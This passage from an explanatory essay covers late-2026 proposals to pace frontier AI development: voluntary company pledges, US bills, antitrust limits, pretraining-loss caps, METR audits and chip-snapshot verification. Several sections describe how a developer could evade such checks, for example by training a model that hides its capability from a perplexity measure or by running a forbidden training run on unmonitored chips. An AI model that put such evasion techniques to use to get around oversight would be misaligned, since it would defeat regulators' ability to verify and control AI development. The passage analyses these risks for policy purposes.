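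The White House later added deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by 31 January 2027. A company that missed a deadline would break its word to the president, who might respond harshly or not at all. Because its rivals can't predict the response, it is less useful to them than a known penalty would be.

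### Proposals for a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

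The outline would bind frontier developers only if Congress enacted something like it, though Anthropic says it has begun to act on the principles voluntarily. Companies that complied would still be legally liable for harm they caused through carelessness, and states could pass stricter laws in most areas.

By then, Congress had several bills before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three main ones. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. For a developer, the risk of being unable to sell a model it has already built is probably a stronger deterrent than a modest fine.

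The bills differ in how early and how firmly the government would act. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for eighteen months, but Amodei expected much more dangerous agents within six to twelve months.

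A fourth bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, as Reason magazine reported in November.

None of these was law in early December. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans but might move once the Democrats took control of both houses in January, although the White House might still resist it. Five months after the letter, the companies had promised to let more people see their work, but no one was required to slow down.

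### Competition law

AI companies can't simply agree among themselves how fast to develop AI. Competition law generally bars rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce or develop, and a joint slowdown could look much like a cartel.

Safety is not an automatic defence for an agreement that limits competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected any defence based on the claim that competition itself was harmful. Regulators have good reason to be strict, because a coordinated slowdown can harm the public, as one among German carmakers did. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of 875 million euros for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

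Even a conditional pledge carries some antitrust risk. Valassis, an American printer of newspaper coupon inserts, once described on a call with investors the terms on which it would stop undercutting its main rival. The US Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, and the company settled the case in 2006. An AI company that announced exactly how far it would slow down if its rivals did the same might face a similar complaint, although a regulator could well distinguish a pledge about safety from one about prices.

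A law avoids most of this difficulty. American companies may generally lobby together for a rule, even one that reduces competition, and obeying the rule doesn't require an agreement between them. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Altman has said that OpenAI needn't wait for legislation or an exemption before addressing safety. Both can be right, because a company can give evaluators access on its own, while a joint limit on progress is the step most likely to break the law.

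### Developers who stay outside

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. It would also do little to control open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that make them work so that anyone can download, run and alter them. Nobody can recall such a model once people have copied it.

How much this matters depends on the leaders' advantage and on how far they slow down. Suppose the leaders are *L* months ahead. They slow to a fraction *u* of their old pace, while the followers continue at a fraction *v* of theirs, and both paces were originally the same. The followers catch up after

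*L*/(*v* − *u*)

months. With a six-month lead and followers at full speed, the leaders have six months if they stop completely and a year if they go at half speed. If the followers had been relying partly on the leaders' discoveries and their own pace falls to three-quarters, the leaders have two years at half speed.

Amodei similarly argues that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". But the followers eventually catch up, and the leaders then have to bring them into the agreement, speed up again or accept them as equals.

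ABC News describes three levels of agreement that Amodei thinks governments might reach with China. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would be a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side its deterrent. But counting missiles was much easier than measuring research. Amodei also wants to keep the American controls on chip exports, which could lengthen the American lead but might make China less willing to sign any agreement.

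### How to measure the pace

A limit has to apply to something inspectors can measure. Computing power is the obvious candidate because it depends on large, expensive buildings, but developers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better methods account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for research.

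Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure this effect. They trained small models with the public methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. At a fixed computing budget, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or roughly 88 per cent a year. A cap that froze computing power would not stop that growth. Their computing budget was only 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, so the rate may differ for the largest models.

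OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed measuring the result instead. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. Its loss is

loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

where there are *N* tokens, and each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss. A loss of 0.7 corresponds to a typical probability of about 50 per cent. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, so researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity".

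In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures, accepting that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. He expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 and proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's curve. Each company gave up a little secrecy and saw the other do the same, which may make it easier for them to expect a larger exchange.

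The measure would have to work quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year. At the earlier rate, a developer would take about eleven months to cross Pachocki's window of 0.02. At the later rate, it would take less than seven weeks, so a developer could cross the whole window between a regulator's quarterly meetings. The estimate uses only 13 models, though, and the recent rate depends on a few of them.

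Loss per token is hard to compare across companies because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 0.9 and 0.6. An auditor could remove this distortion by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead.

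Deliberate cheating is harder to remove. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Because the model assigns zero probability to any word containing a Z, its perplexity is infinite, and it looks incapable by that measure. Auditors would spot that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to examine the company's training methods and data, and perhaps train the model further to reveal its full abilities. A company might also make the measure less reliable by changing its methods for legitimate reasons.

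The more basic problem is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems by trial and reward. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining alone would encourage developers to get more out of this second stage, which has its own alignment problems. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build better systems despite the limit.

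Developers could also keep improving their methods while they waited. By Patel and Han's figures, two years of unused improvements would add up to a 3.5-fold gain in efficiency for anyone who broke the limit, or for everyone once it ended. Meanwhile, thieves might take the new methods to a developer outside the agreement. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang and would therefore limit research on training methods as well. They still support a limit on loss alone if a reasonable third party judges compliance. An overhang makes a delay harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained.

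Loss has faults, but it is probably a better guide than computing power alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, who prefers it because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three further measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Lorica thinks the first two deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of model performance. Ability tests have their own difficulty. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the abilities most relevant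 to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

### Verification

In an early test of outside access, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative because it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

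Competition thus makes verification harder, because rivals may learn how to catch up from the evidence that a company is keeping its word. A rival would have to trust METR's judgement without seeing the reasons for it. Even with access to the redacted evidence, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. An inspector in that position will sometimes accuse an honest company or clear a dishonest one.

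Inspectors can learn less about a company's secrets by checking its chips. Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that AI chips should occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would test whether the snapshots from a sample of chips matched them. If a forbidden run used a fraction *f* of the chips, the chance that at least one of *n* random checks would find it is

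1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a run used 1 per cent of the chips, a hundred checks would have a 63 per cent chance of detecting it, and three hundred would have a 95 per cent chance. With three hundred checks instead of a hundred, the smallest penalty needed to deter a firm in the ten-firm game would fall from about 7.9 to about 5.3.

The calculation covers only chips that the inspectors know about, so Shavit would also have the inspectors track chip sales to prevent secret stockpiles. This approach suits a limit on large training runs. It would be much less useful for enforcing a limit on research into better methods, because researchers can test many ideas on a few chips.

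### Whom the rules would favour

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", the term for companies shaping regulation to serve themselves, according to a December report in Axios. The suspicion is reasonable, because market leaders are the ones asking for rules, and rules often cost small firms proportionately more. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on them, while a company with $100 million would spend half.

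Whether a rule protects the leaders depends on its design. A cap on capability would tend to shrink their lead because it stops them first and lets others catch up, while a costly licence required of every developer would tend to preserve it. Amodei also opposes weakening liability and overriding most state laws, which counts somewhat against the charge of self-interest, since established companies often want protection from liability and state laws. A self-interested proposal can still be good, but legislators have reason to exempt small developers and to get advice from people the leading companies don't pay.

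A related objection is that a limit gives power to whoever enforces it. A government that decides which models a company may train could favor its friends, punish its critics or exempt its own military projects. If a rule delayed only public release, developers could use their strongest models internally while everybody else waited. Published criteria, appeals to a court and an expiry date would reduce these dangers. But enforcement needs some secrecy, as the redactions at Anthropic showed, and secrecy makes abuse harder to notice.

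### What a delay would cost

Slowing down also postpones whatever good AI would do. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, some people who would otherwise have lived will die during any delay.

We can compare this loss with the gain in safety, very roughly. Suppose AI would bring a constant benefit every year for *H* years unless a catastrophe ended it at the start. A delay of *t* years loses *t* years of benefit. It is worth having if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than

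*t*/*H*

If *H* is 100 years, a one-year delay has to reduce the risk by more than one percentage point. Someone who counts only the people alive today might set *H* at 40, which raises the threshold to 2.5 points. This calculation leaves out any harm from the catastrophe beyond the lost benefits, which would favour delay. It also leaves out the chance that a careless rival uses the time to take the lead, which would weaken the case for delay.

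How much a slowdown reduces risk depends on what people do with the extra time. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about controlling dangerous ones. He now believes that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Critics can fairly ask for evidence, since a delay would reduce the risk much less if developers used it to improve their training methods.

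### Critics who want more

Others consider the proposals much too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, agrees with Amodei about liability and state laws but objects to the assumption that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

Mowshowitz also criticises the strategy behind them, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Anthropic tries to stay near the front and set an example that its rivals will copy. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore encouraging others to race towards superintelligence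 as well as better practices, and that by Amodei's own account it could set an example from second place.

Larsen and colleagues want a slowdown now because they think alignment, security and society's preparations are all inadequate. They see a limit on pretraining loss as one part of a stronger regime. The bill from Sanders and Casar goes further and would ban superintelligent AI, which would avoid the problem of choosing a safe speed. It would need the strictest enforcement, because a developer that evaded the ban would have no competitors.
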